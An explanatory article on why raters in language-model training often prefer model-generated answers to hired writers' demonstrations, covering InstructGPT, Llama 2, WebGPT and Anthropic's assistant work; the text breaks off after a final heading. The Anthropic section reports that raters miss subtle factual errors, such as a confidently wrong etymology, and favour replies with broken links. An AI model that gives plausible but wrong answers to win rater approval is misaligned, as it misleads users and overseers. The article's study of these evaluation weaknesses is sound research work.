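# Raters' preference for model-generated answers over human-written demonstrations in language model training

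## How people teach a chat model by writing answers and by comparing them

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained to answer requests rather than just continue a text. Writers compose answers for the model to imitate, and raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. Since 2020, several developers have found that raters like the model's answers as much as the human-written ones or more, which is surprising because the model learned to answer by copying people.

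Most developers' methods descend from the procedure OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, which mostly continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that procedure. Developers have since added many stages, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats the InstructGPT procedure as the canonical starting point.

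### A shopping list from a recipe

One InstructGPT prompt asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe mentions its ingredients in passing and gives an amount for only one, half a cup of cheese. A contractor wrote the demonstration, which is the answer for the model to imitate. It lists nine ingredients on one line, separated by commas, without amounts.

Ouyang and colleagues print two machine answers beside it. GPT-3 continued the recipe with an instruction to bake the dish instead of producing a list. InstructGPT began with much the same stray instruction but then gave a proper list of ten items with amounts, including eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. Nearly all of those amounts are made up. The list also includes a cup of zucchini pulp, which a shopper wouldn't need to buy because it comes out of the zucchini.

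The paper doesn't include a rater's verdict on this prompt, so the one here is hypothetical. The rater sees two answers from the model. Answer A is the list with amounts. Answer B, made up for this example, gives the writer's nine ingredients as plain bullet points. A is more useful in a shop, while B contains nothing false. In this example, the rater picks A.

The rest of the procedure turns these two scraps of human work, the writer's line and the rater's choice, into changes in the model.

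### Imitating the writer

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This explains GPT-3's strange answer, because on a web page, another step usually follows several steps of a recipe.

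Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the method and changes the text. The training material now consists of prompts with demonstrations, and developers adjust the model to maximise the probability of the writer's words:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the writer's answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the billions of numbers that make up the model. The inner sum covers only the answer. Lambert explains that developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to respond rather than to predict what users will ask. In the zucchini example, training raises the probability of "beef" given the prompt and "zucchini", then the probability of "onion" after "beef", and so on to the end of the line.

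Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, that this objective does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. The model is penalized exactly as much for putting probability on "chicken" where the writer wrote "mushroom" as for putting it on "courgette" where the writer wrote "zucchini", although the first is a serious error and the second is a synonym. The objective also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the careless ones.

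For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 39 for prompts from customers.

Even at this stage, the SFT model could get higher ratings from people without getting better at predicting the writers' text. Its predictions on held-back demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the training data, but further passes still raised its ratings. The researchers made 16 passes in total.

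### Predicting the rater

A preference comparison is a rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts, with the same team that supplied the demonstrations. The choices are noisy, as two of these contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons rest on one person's opinion because of cost.

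No developer can pay people to read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict what the raters would choose. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of contests between pairs, connects scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

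The chance that A beats B is the logistic function, $\sigma$, of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%.

To train the reward model, developers adjust it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. They do this by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. Suppose an early version of the reward model scores the list with amounts (A) at 0.2 and the plain bullet points (B) at 0.6. The formula then gives A only a 40% chance of winning. But the rater picked A, so the adjustment raises A's score and lowers B's. After thousands of such corrections, the model has learned whatever features tend to go with winning. The rater's choice of A alone doesn't show whether the reason was its usefulness in a shop, its length, or the mere presence of numbers.

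The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and developers can choose where to put zero. Both OpenAI teams put it at the average score of the human-written texts, which were the demonstrations for InstructGPT and the human summaries for the Reddit project. A positive score therefore places a text above the human average, as far as the reward model can measure.

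Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, so they were wrong about three times in ten. Contractors agreed with one another only slightly more often than that 69.6%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The SFT model receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimisation, in the case of InstructGPT) changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts for this, with no human answers attached. The quantity to maximise is

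$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the score. The second is a penalty that grows as the new model gives its answers much higher probability than the SFT model did, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model can learn to write text that scores well but reads badly, because the reward model was trained only on the kind of answers raters compared.

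RLHF thus trains the model to produce answers that raters approve of, or at least are predicted to approve of, rather than to reproduce the writers' answers. The writers' answers still influence the result, because RLHF starts from a model trained on them and penalizes departures from that model.

### Drawing answers from the model

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so many answers to a prompt are possible. The temperature, $T$, controls how far the draws stray from the most probable tokens. Software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, these stay the same at a temperature of 1, become 94% and 6% at 0.5, and become 67% and 33% at 2. At 0 the model always produces the most probable token.

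The right temperature depends on the purpose. Stiennon and colleagues used 0 for their final tests with raters because higher temperatures gave worse summaries. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, a report on Meta's chat models, wanted raters to compare more varied answers, so they varied the temperature and drew the two answers from different versions of the model.

Variety also makes selection possible. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw $n$ answers to one prompt, score them all with the reward model and keep the highest. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees only the first. The gain can be large even for small $n$. A single answer has an even chance of scoring in the top half of what the model can produce, while the chance that at least one of four answers does is 15 in 16. A rater might disagree with the reward model about which answers are better.

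Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model. If developers then fine-tune the model on the selected answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, which Lambert says typically uses 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. The model writes the new training text, and humans contribute through the choice of answers.

### Win rates, and why parity is surprising

Developers usually report the results as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one source's answer to another's. If both answers came from the same source, each would win half the time on average, so 50% means parity, or a score difference of zero in the Bradley–Terry formula. The win rate doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer the winning answers. A 60% win rate could come from slight preferences in many comparisons, or from strong preferences in a few and chance in the rest.

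A win rate also means little unless the reader knows what the model was compared with. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had some worked examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used their own SFT model as the main baseline, so these results do not show whether raters would have preferred InstructGPT's answers to the contractors' demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues did compare their models with people, and their win rate is the share of model summaries that raters preferred to the Reddit poster's own summary.

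A model can win fewer than half of its comparisons and still win more often than it loses, because some end in ties. When Touvron and colleagues compared their largest chat model with ChatGPT, their model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Without the ties, its win rate was 53%.

If SFT produced a perfect imitator of the human writers, the model would give good and bad answers in the same proportions as they do, and raters would choose its answers half the time. Any flaw in the imitation should lower that figure, so 50% looks like the maximum for a model that only copies. A higher win rate after RLHF is less surprising, because that stage trains the model directly for raters' approval. But Touvron and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned with SFT alone gave answers "often competitive" with the human-written ones.

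There are four main possible explanations for why raters prefer the model's answers to human-written demonstrations. The demonstrations may have been poorly written. Raters may favour qualities such as length and polish, whether or not these make an answer better. People may be able to recognise a better answer than they can write. Or training may make the model's answers better than the demonstrations, by removing the scattered errors of individual writers and then selecting the best of what the model can produce.

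## What the Llama 2 report found and what it did not measure

Touvron and colleagues at Meta based the phrase "often competitive" on a check of 180 examples, which they did to assess the quality of the demonstrations Meta was buying. They had started supervised fine-tuning with public instruction datasets, but many of these lacked the variety and quality they wanted for dialogue. Results improved notably when they set aside millions of public examples and used a much smaller number that Meta commissioned from vendors. The trained model's quality still varied markedly depending on which vendor had supplied the demonstrations, so they decided to check them closely. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

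### The check of 180 examples

For the check, the researchers compared handwritten answers with samples from the SFT model through what they call "manual scrutiny". They were surprised to find that the samples were often competitive with the handwritten answers, and took this as a sign that Meta could move its annotators from writing demonstrations to comparing answers. The report describes the check in only two sentences.

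Touvron and colleagues don't claim in those two sentences that raters preferred the model's answers to the human ones. They give no win rate and don't mention any outside raters. "Often competitive" could also describe a model that loses most of the time. If its answer was as good as the writer's for 72 of the 180 prompts and worse for the other 108, the phrase would still be a fair description, even though the model had never beaten the writer.

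The samples also came from the SFT model, so whatever made them competitive, it wasn't training on raters' choices.

Touvron and colleagues leave out much of what a reader needs to interpret the check. They do not say who judged the answers or whether the judges knew which were the model's. If the judges had built the model and knew which answers were its own, they could have favoured them. The report also does not state whether the 180 prompts were new to the model. Meta fine-tuned for two passes over its demonstrations, so if the prompts came from the training set, the model had already seen the writer's answer to each of them twice and might have reproduced parts of it. The report gives no lengths for either set of answers, so the model's answers could have looked more thorough just because they were longer. It also omits the temperature and whether the model's answers came from one sample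 per prompt or several.

Meta ran a stricter test elsewhere in the same project, when it compared its finished chat models with competitors such as ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Three raters saw each pair of answers in random order and chose on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Meta also checked whether the win rate against ChatGPT varied with the number of words, and saw no trend. It reported no such test against handwritten answers. A count of wins among the 180 examples would have helped, but it would have given only a rough estimate, because an observed win rate of 50% in 180 comparisons is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 57%.

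Touvron and colleagues give a little more detail about the human side of the comparison. Meta's annotators had to pass four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the last, candidates wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta graded each answer by hand. Reviewers then read the annotators' work, corrected small faults of grammar, structure or style, and rejected anything that needed major changes. Touvron and colleagues do not say whether the 180 handwritten answers had already gone through this review, so the answers the model matched may have been edited text, or may have included some that Meta would have rejected.

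### What Meta did next

The check was limited, but it helped shift the work of Meta's annotators to writing prompts and comparing pairs of the model's answers. They marked the answer they preferred as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 for every demonstration, in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last contained 249,356.

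Annotators had to keep comparing new answers because a reward model trained on an old version's answers quickly loses accuracy on a new version's. The comparisons also became harder as the model improved, with annotators marking a much larger share of pairs as negligibly different or unsure.

*Multilingual Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues (2024), repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on its comparison data, which would be nearly $6 a comparison.

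Meta also changed the text it used for fine-tuning, from writers' demonstrations to the model's own answers. Until the fourth RLHF version, its only RLHF method was rejection sampling, which used the model's best-scoring answer to each prompt as the "new gold standard". The change made the third version worse at composing rhyming lines, but later versions recovered after Touvron and colleagues added the best samples from earlier rounds to the training data.

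For safety training, Meta had annotators write prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer and then write a safe reply. The researchers noticed that the model's safe answers were "often more detailed than what the average annotator writes", and they switched entirely to RLHF after only a few thousand of these demonstrations.

That remark goes further than "competitive", since it puts the model ahead of people in one respect. But it compares the model with the average annotator, covers only the cases where the model's answer was safe, and comes without a count. More detail also doesn't always make an answer better. Touvron and colleagues warn that the finished model sometimes responds "with too many safety details".

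### The argument of "Beyond Human Supervision"

Many of the researchers began the project preferring demonstrations, which carry a denser signal. A model learns from every word of a written answer, while a comparison provides only a single choice. In a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision", Touvron and colleagues explain why they came to favour comparisons.

The Llama 2 report argues that even proficient annotators write with significant variation, and that a model trained on their demonstrations learns all of it, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". The claim about learning follows from how SFT works, but the report only asserts the variation. It did not score the handwritten answers and publish the spread, although the differences it found between vendors also suggest that quality varies.

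The Llama 2 report also says that the most skilled annotators set a ceiling on what the model can do. It gives no data for this, and the claim isn't obvious, since the model also has knowledge from pretraining that no single annotator has. The claim is at least consistent with the 180 examples, because a model below such a ceiling could still match or beat a typical writer.

Touvron and colleagues write that annotators are "arguably less subject to discrepancy" when they compare two answers than when they write their own. Testing this would require measuring how much people differ at each task, but the paper has figures only for comparing. When three raters compared the helpfulness of two chat models, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Agreement was lowest for models of similar quality.

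The reward model's accuracy followed the same pattern. It predicted the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called the winner significantly better, but 54.7% of the time, close to chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. So raters may well agree about which answers are bad, but they agree much less about which of two decent answers is better.

Agreement about bad answers might be enough for the next step of the argument, which is that RLHF should train the model to stop producing answers that raters consistently reject. Touvron and colleagues show data only for this step. They plot the distribution of answers for successive versions of the model, from SFT through RLHF, and note that the worst answers gradually disappear and the whole distribution shifts to the right.

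The plot is evidence that RLHF improved on SFT, but it compares only versions of the model, so it doesn't show that either one wrote better answers than the human writers. If the scores came from the reward model, as the surrounding discussion suggests, some of the shift was inevitable, since RLHF trains the model to raise those scores.

Some independent evidence suggests that the improvement was real. In a separate test, the reward models' scores broadly matched three annotators' quality ratings of the same answers. Touvron and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the latest version against ChatGPT. GPT-4 chose Meta's model more than 60% of the time, although by a smaller margin than Meta's own reward models did.

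The Llama 2 report also argues that the model may produce an answer better than even the best annotators would write, and that annotators can still recognise it as better when comparing answers. It supports this by analogy with art, which most people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists. A proper test would have the same people write answers and judge them, but the report includes no such test.

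In its discussion, the Llama 2 report suggests that the "superior writing abilities" of language models are "fundamentally driven by RLHF". This seems to conflict with its check of 180 examples, where the model's answers were "often competitive" with handwritten ones without any RLHF. The two findings could both be true if SFT brought the model roughly level with its writers and RLHF then made it better than them. That is plausible, but the paper does not compare the RLHF model's answers with handwritten ones, so it does not test whether they are superior.

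### The two papers cited as evidence

Touvron and colleagues cite two papers about ChatGPT to support the claim that models surpass human annotators at certain tasks. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, measured only labelling. They gave ChatGPT and crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the same instructions for sorting tweets and news articles into categories. One task was to decide whether a tweet was about content moderation, and another was to decide whether it was for or against repealing Section 230, a US law central to that subject.

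Across 6,183 documents, ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. The study counted a label as accurate if it matched those of trained annotators, who were political science students, so it could not have shown ChatGPT to be more accurate than they were.

ChatGPT was more consistent than the human annotators. Two runs at the default temperature gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained annotators and 56% for two crowd workers. However, agreement between two runs of one model is different from agreement between two people, and the task did not involve writing answers that somebody would want to read.

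Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, tested ChatGPT on labelling and a small amount of writing. They took 795 tweets from a dataset of implicitly hateful posts and asked ChatGPT to say whether each was hateful and explain why in one sentence. ChatGPT agreed with the dataset's label on 80% of them. When crowd workers judged the other 20% without seeing any explanation, they tended to side with ChatGPT.

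The writing part covers 100 of the tweets. Crowd workers rated ChatGPT's explanations as clearer than the human-written ones, by 5.39 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale, but did not rate the two significantly differently on how informative they were. Huang and colleagues describe ChatGPT's explanations as comparable in quality to those written by human annotators.

Even the advantage in clarity is hard to interpret, because the people and the model did different tasks. The human annotators wrote down what a hateful tweet implied, while ChatGPT explained why the tweet was or wasn't hateful. In the example Huang and colleagues print, the human text is four words long, and ChatGPT's three explanations run from about 20 to 40 words. A reader could easily find a full sentence clearer even if the annotator did the task well.

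Neither team tested whether RLHF was the cause, which would have required giving the same task to one model before and after RLHF. Both teams used only the finished ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues write that RLHF drives the superiority of models, "as documented in" these papers. They may have meant only that the papers document models surpassing annotators at certain tasks. The papers support that narrower claim for crowd workers who assign labels, but provide little support for it in writing tasks.

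### A stronger retelling

Others broadened the finding again when they cited it. Zhu and colleagues attribute to Llama 2 the claim that "synthesized SFT data is competitive with human-annotated SFT data". They omit the report's qualifier "often" and the fact that the claim rests on 180 examples.

Zhu and colleagues also make a claim about training data, whereas Meta's researchers compared answers. Testing that claim would require training one model on handwritten answers and another on synthetic ones, then comparing the two models. The 180-example check did not do this. Meta's samples also came from a model that had just been trained on answers by Meta's own writers, while many synthetic datasets come from other sources. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the answers in Bactrian-X, a collection in 52 languages.

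Zhu and colleagues infer that this is why so much SFT data now comes partly or wholly from models, but the dates in their own survey are evidence against that. They list four model-generated datasets, CAMEL, Guanaco, Bactrian-X and OpenOrca, from between March and June 2023. Meta was still training Llama 2 until July of that year, so the people who built those datasets can't have been acting on its report.

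## Two experiments that set model answers against those of hired writers

By the time Llama 2 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a count of how often raters preferred a model's answer to a hired writer's. In both cases, raters chose the model's answer slightly more than half the time. Meta never published such a count for its own model and writers.

### The same browser for writers and model

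OpenAI's count comes from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web before it answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) took nearly all their questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The model works in a text-only browser. At each step it receives the question, the text of the current page and a summary of its past actions, and replies with a single command, such as running a Bing search, following a link or scrolling down. One command copies a passage from the page into a list of references. When browsing ends, the model writes its answer from the question and the saved passages, and cites them by number. The writers used a graphical version of the same browser, with essentially the same information and the same actions available.

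A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. OpenAI collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, or roughly 1,550 hours of writing and 3,600 hours of judging. The demonstrations were much longer than InstructGPT's, most of which had a few dozen tokens or fewer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* that the writers' answers in WebGPT's test set averaged 119 words.

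OpenAI hired 56 contractors through Upwork and Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. The paper describes a single pool of contractors for both tasks. It doesn't report how many people did both, or whether raters could be shown their own answers. Some overlap seems likely, because five people supplied about half of the data.

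Writers and raters received separate instructions, but both sets stressed that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. Raters read each answer with its references, could mark each claim as supported or unsupported, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. OpenAI asked them to give the most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer addressed the core question, and less to coherence and irrelevant material.

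Raters didn't have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. For most of the project, nine tasks out of ten required only the final verdict, so it's unclear how often raters went through an answer claim by claim. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement.

For the main test, Nakano and colleagues used their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on questions they had kept out of training. It produced 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Raters preferred that answer to the writer's 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

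Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain the preference for the model's answers. OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT describes them as about as factually accurate as the writers'. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the model did worse than people.

### Why the writers were a better test than Reddit

Nakano and colleagues also compared the model's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question, and the model won 69% of the time. They consider the 56% figure more meaningful, even though it is lower.

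Their reasons concern what the raters could see and what the human writers were trying to do. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so Nakano and colleagues removed the citations from the model's answers, which left raters without the references that make an answer easy to check. They also hired new raters for this test and gave them only brief instructions, to get closer to the judgement of ordinary users, but this made it harder to know what the raters were looking for.

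Even without its citations, a WebGPT answer doesn't read like a Reddit post, so raters could have guessed which was which. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) offers some evidence of the difference in style. It measured single-word overlap between answers and their source documents at 0.64 for WebGPT's human writers and 0.09 for Reddit users. Part of that gap exists because the Reddit answers came first and researchers matched them with Wikipedia passages afterwards. But WebGPT's writers clearly stayed close to their sources, and so did the model. Chen and colleagues had annotators check 100 of the model's answers and found that the passages the model had saved fully supported 95% of the sentences.

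People on ELI5 also want original, simple explanations, which the raters had no instructions to reward. Many questions there attract only a few low-effort answers. One question that Nakano and colleagues picked at random was why society decided that certain words are "bad". The top Reddit answer recommends a podcast about swearing and adds that curse words and swear words are different.

The hired writer's answer to the same question has three references and obviously took some work, but it wanders, beginning with obscenity law and then spending most of its length on the history of two racial slurs. It also repeats a claim from Dictionary.com that one of the comparisons behind the slurs goes back "hundreds of centuries", which would be at least 20,000 years. A rater following the instructions might well have marked this claim as supported, since it does appear in the source.

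The model's answer stays closer to the question. It explains that words have different histories, and that most bad words concern subjects people avoid in public or insult somebody's religion, skin colour or gender. Nearly all of this paraphrases one page from a Vermont radio station. The paper doesn't report which answer raters preferred, but the model could plausibly beat the podcast recommendation more easily than it could beat the writer's answer.

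A later study suggests that a model doesn't need a browser to write answers that raters prefer to Reddit's. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked specialists in seven fields to compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a version of GPT-3 that had no web access. The specialists preferred GPT-3's answers 61.8% of the time on average.

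### What imitation alone would have achieved

WebGPT's model learned to browse and answer by imitating the writers, and a reward model then picked the best of 64 answers it generated. It matters which of these two steps put its answers ahead of the writers'. Nakano and colleagues compared the best-of-64 answers with single answers from the same model after imitation alone, and the best-of-64 answers won 68% of the time. They report no direct comparison between the single answers and the writers', but we can estimate the result with the Bradley–Terry formula.

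Run backwards, the formula turns a win rate $w$ into a difference in score, known as the log-odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A win rate of 56% gives the best-of-64 answers a lead of $\ln(0.56/0.44) \approx 0.24$ over the writers. A win rate of 68% gives them a lead of $\ln(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$ over plain imitation. Plain imitation therefore scores $0.24 - 0.75 = -0.51$ relative to the writers, and

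$$\sigma(-0.51) \approx 0.37$$

So the model would have beaten the writers only about 37% of the time if it had given a single answer after imitation training alone.

This 37% is inferred rather than measured, and the inference assumes that one scale of quality can describe all three sources of answers. That could be wrong. Raters might prefer best-of-64 answers to single ones because they contain fewer blunders, but choose between the model and a writer for another reason, such as the choice of sources. In that case, the scores couldn't simply be added together.

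The calculation also assumes similar questions, raters and standards in both tests. This seems reasonable, since 98% of the project's comparisons used ELI5 questions and Nakano and colleagues judged the writers' answers using their usual procedure.

The two win rates are uncertain too. OpenAI's released test set has 271 questions. If each win rate came from one comparison per question, and the errors were independent, the 95% range for the estimate would be wide, from about 30% to 46%, but entirely below half.

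OpenAI's model trained with reinforcement learning beat the one trained only by imitation 58% of the time. By the same method, this implies a win rate of about 45% against the writers when the model gives one answer per question. By this estimate, the model needed the selection among 64 answers to beat the writers.

Nakano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more directly. They take the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they wouldn't expect a model to pass 50% by imitation, though they allow that it could by being "less noisy" than the people it copies. If the 37% is about right, any such effect was too small to make up for the flaws in the imitation.

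Even the plain imitator had some help from human judgement, because Nakano and colleagues used raters' verdicts and reward model scores to choose its temperature and number of passes through the demonstrations. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had originally seen between imitation and reinforcement learning, so an untuned imitator would probably have done worse than 37%.

OpenAI could have bought more demonstrations instead. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the model's score by about 0.13, on the same scale as the 0.51 deficit. If that trend had continued, plain imitation would have needed about four doublings to match the writers. This would have required nearly 100,000 demonstrations and more than 20,000 extra hours of writing, against the 3,600 hours OpenAI spent on comparisons. The trend might well have flattened before then.

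These results suggest that the advantage came from using a model of human judgement to select answers. Selection requires several answers to choose from, and the model had 64 attempts at each question while the writer had one. Each attempt could follow different links, and the reward model could then compare the results. Nakano and colleagues give this as one possible reason why selection worked better than reinforcement learning.

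The extra attempts may have produced better sources as well as better prose. Chen and colleagues examined 20 of the questions and judged that the model's saved passages contained enough information to answer 85% of them, compared with 50% for the writers' passages. The sample is small, but the gap is large. A writer who could also have collected 64 sets of passages and kept the best one might have won.

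The estimate also fits with what Meta saw later, since a model with a 37% win rate is still "often competitive" with its writers.

### Anthropic's hired writers

Anthropic's comparison appears in Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its 52-billion-parameter chat models hadn't learned from the writers they were compared with. Anthropic skipped SFT on demonstrations and relied on RLHF, starting from a model that behaved as if its prompt contained a few sample dialogues. The experiment therefore tests only whether the models could match competent people, not whether a model can outperform the writers it learned to imitate.

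Bai and colleagues hired the writers on Upwork, separately from the raters, and chose them for their previous writing work and good reviews. After seeing some examples, the writers wrote whole conversations between a person and a nearly ideal assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant's last reply and had two models each write a replacement. They had trained one model to be helpful and harmless, and the other only to be helpful.

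Each model generated 17 replies, Anthropic's reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the median one in the comparison. This is much milder selection than WebGPT's. The median reply fairly represents what the model usually produces, although choosing it does exclude the model's worst replies.

Raters preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's answers to the writers' answers 56% of the time (the paper's introduction rounds this differently, to "about 57%") and the helpful-only model's answers 51% of the time. The match with WebGPT's 56% is a coincidence, since the two experiments have little in common.

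By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that beats the writers 56% of the time should beat one that does so 51% of the time in about 55% of direct comparisons. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found this inconsistent with their existing ranking of the two models, which came from raters' ordinary conversations. They suspect that the writers' prompts differed from what raters usually ask, and they drew the writers on their chart as a wide band rather than a line.

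This case shows how chained win rates can mislead, which is a reason to be cautious about the 37%. WebGPT's tests, however, at least drew their questions from the same forum.

### Easy questions and errors that raters miss

Bai and colleagues were cautious about their result. Few of the writers' prompts tried to trick the models, and many seemed to the researchers to be "softball questions". They doubted that many people would get much practical value from this kind of help. They thought they could easily write questions that people would answer better than the models, and they expected the models to fall well short of a sophisticated human assistant working over chat.

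They had some grounds for this. When they asked their model whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes. After they pointed out that seven is five plus two, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

One of the softball questions asks for everything the assistant knows about fracking, including how it works, whether it harms the environment and whether it creates jobs. The writer's 37-word reply begins with an admission that they don't know exactly how fracking works. It then mentions pollution, earthquakes and unsafe jobs, and adds a statistic about accidents that Bai and colleagues call arguably misleading.

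The model's 86-word answer explained that fracking forces water and chemicals into the ground at high pressure to release oil, then set out the economic and environmental arguments. Bai and colleagues say that the model's response may simply be better. It's hard to disagree, but the writer's answer was weak for a text that was supposed to show an ideal assistant. Nothing in the task prevented the writer from looking up how fracking works.

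Another prompt is a question about the etymology of "gaol", the old British spelling of "jail". The writer traced it to the Medieval Latin "gabiola" and the Old French "gayole", and noted that experts disagree about the origin. The model gave the Latin as "gaolium" and the French as "gaolie". Bai and colleagues say that the model's answer contains subtle mistakes that most readers would struggle to detect without a reference book. The replies sound equally scholarly, so a rater who doesn't look anything up has little reason to prefer the correct one.

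Anthropic's raters mostly didn't check facts. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies with broken web links. The researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues conclude that raters stop penalising a model's errors properly once those errors become subtle enough. WebGPT reduces this problem by showing raters the passages an answer relies on, although those passages can be wrong.

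### How much a 56% win rate can support

Even if two sources of answers are equally good, one can easily win 56% of comparisons by chance in a small test. It takes about 270 comparisons before 56% falls outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. WebGPT's released test set has 271 questions, and Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI collected only one judgement per comparison. On that basis, the 95% range for the true win rate is about 50% to 62%, so the result is barely distinguishable from a tie. The range for the 69% win rate against Reddit is about 63% to 75%, which is a clear win.

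Anthropic reports its win rates against the writers but not the number of comparisons. Its 51% win rate would need about 9,600 comparisons to be distinguishable from chance, so it is best treated as a tie.

More comparisons would narrow these ranges but wouldn't remove the differences in how the answers were produced. WebGPT's answers averaged 160 words, about a third longer than the writers', and raters may favour length for its own sake. But Xu and colleagues found that WebGPT's raters often gave conciseness as a reason for their choice, so it isn't obvious that the extra words helped. The reward model had also been trained on about 16,000 comparisons by the same pool of people who then judged the answers, while the writers may have had only their instructions as a guide to what those people liked. Any of these differences could have shifted the result by six percentage points.

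*WebGLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) reports an outside test of the same model that found the opposite. Liu, Lai and colleagues took 200 of the questions for which OpenAI had published answers, removed the citation marks and asked evaluators to rank the answers of four systems and a person. The largest WebGPT model beat the human answer 45% of the time, and a version with 13 billion parameters did so 18% of the time.

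Liu and colleagues, who were building a rival system, describe the fifth answer only as written by humans, so it could have come from a hired writer or from Reddit. If it came from Reddit, the 45% is far below OpenAI's 69%. If it came from a hired writer, changing the evaluators and the method of judging was enough to turn a narrow win into a narrow loss.

The evidence against a clear lead for the writers is much stronger. If WebGPT's raters generally preferred the writers' answers 60% of the time, a test of 271 questions would almost never have shown them preferring the model's answers 56% of the time. The writers were educated and spent a quarter of an hour on each answer, but raters using criteria very similar to theirs didn't prefer their work.

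## How a model can beat the texts it was trained on

Unbiased raters could prefer a model's answers 56% of the time even if none of those answers was better than the best human one, because the model only has to give bad answers less often than people do. A 56% win rate is therefore not enough to conclude that a model writes better than people can.

### Ranking the human answers

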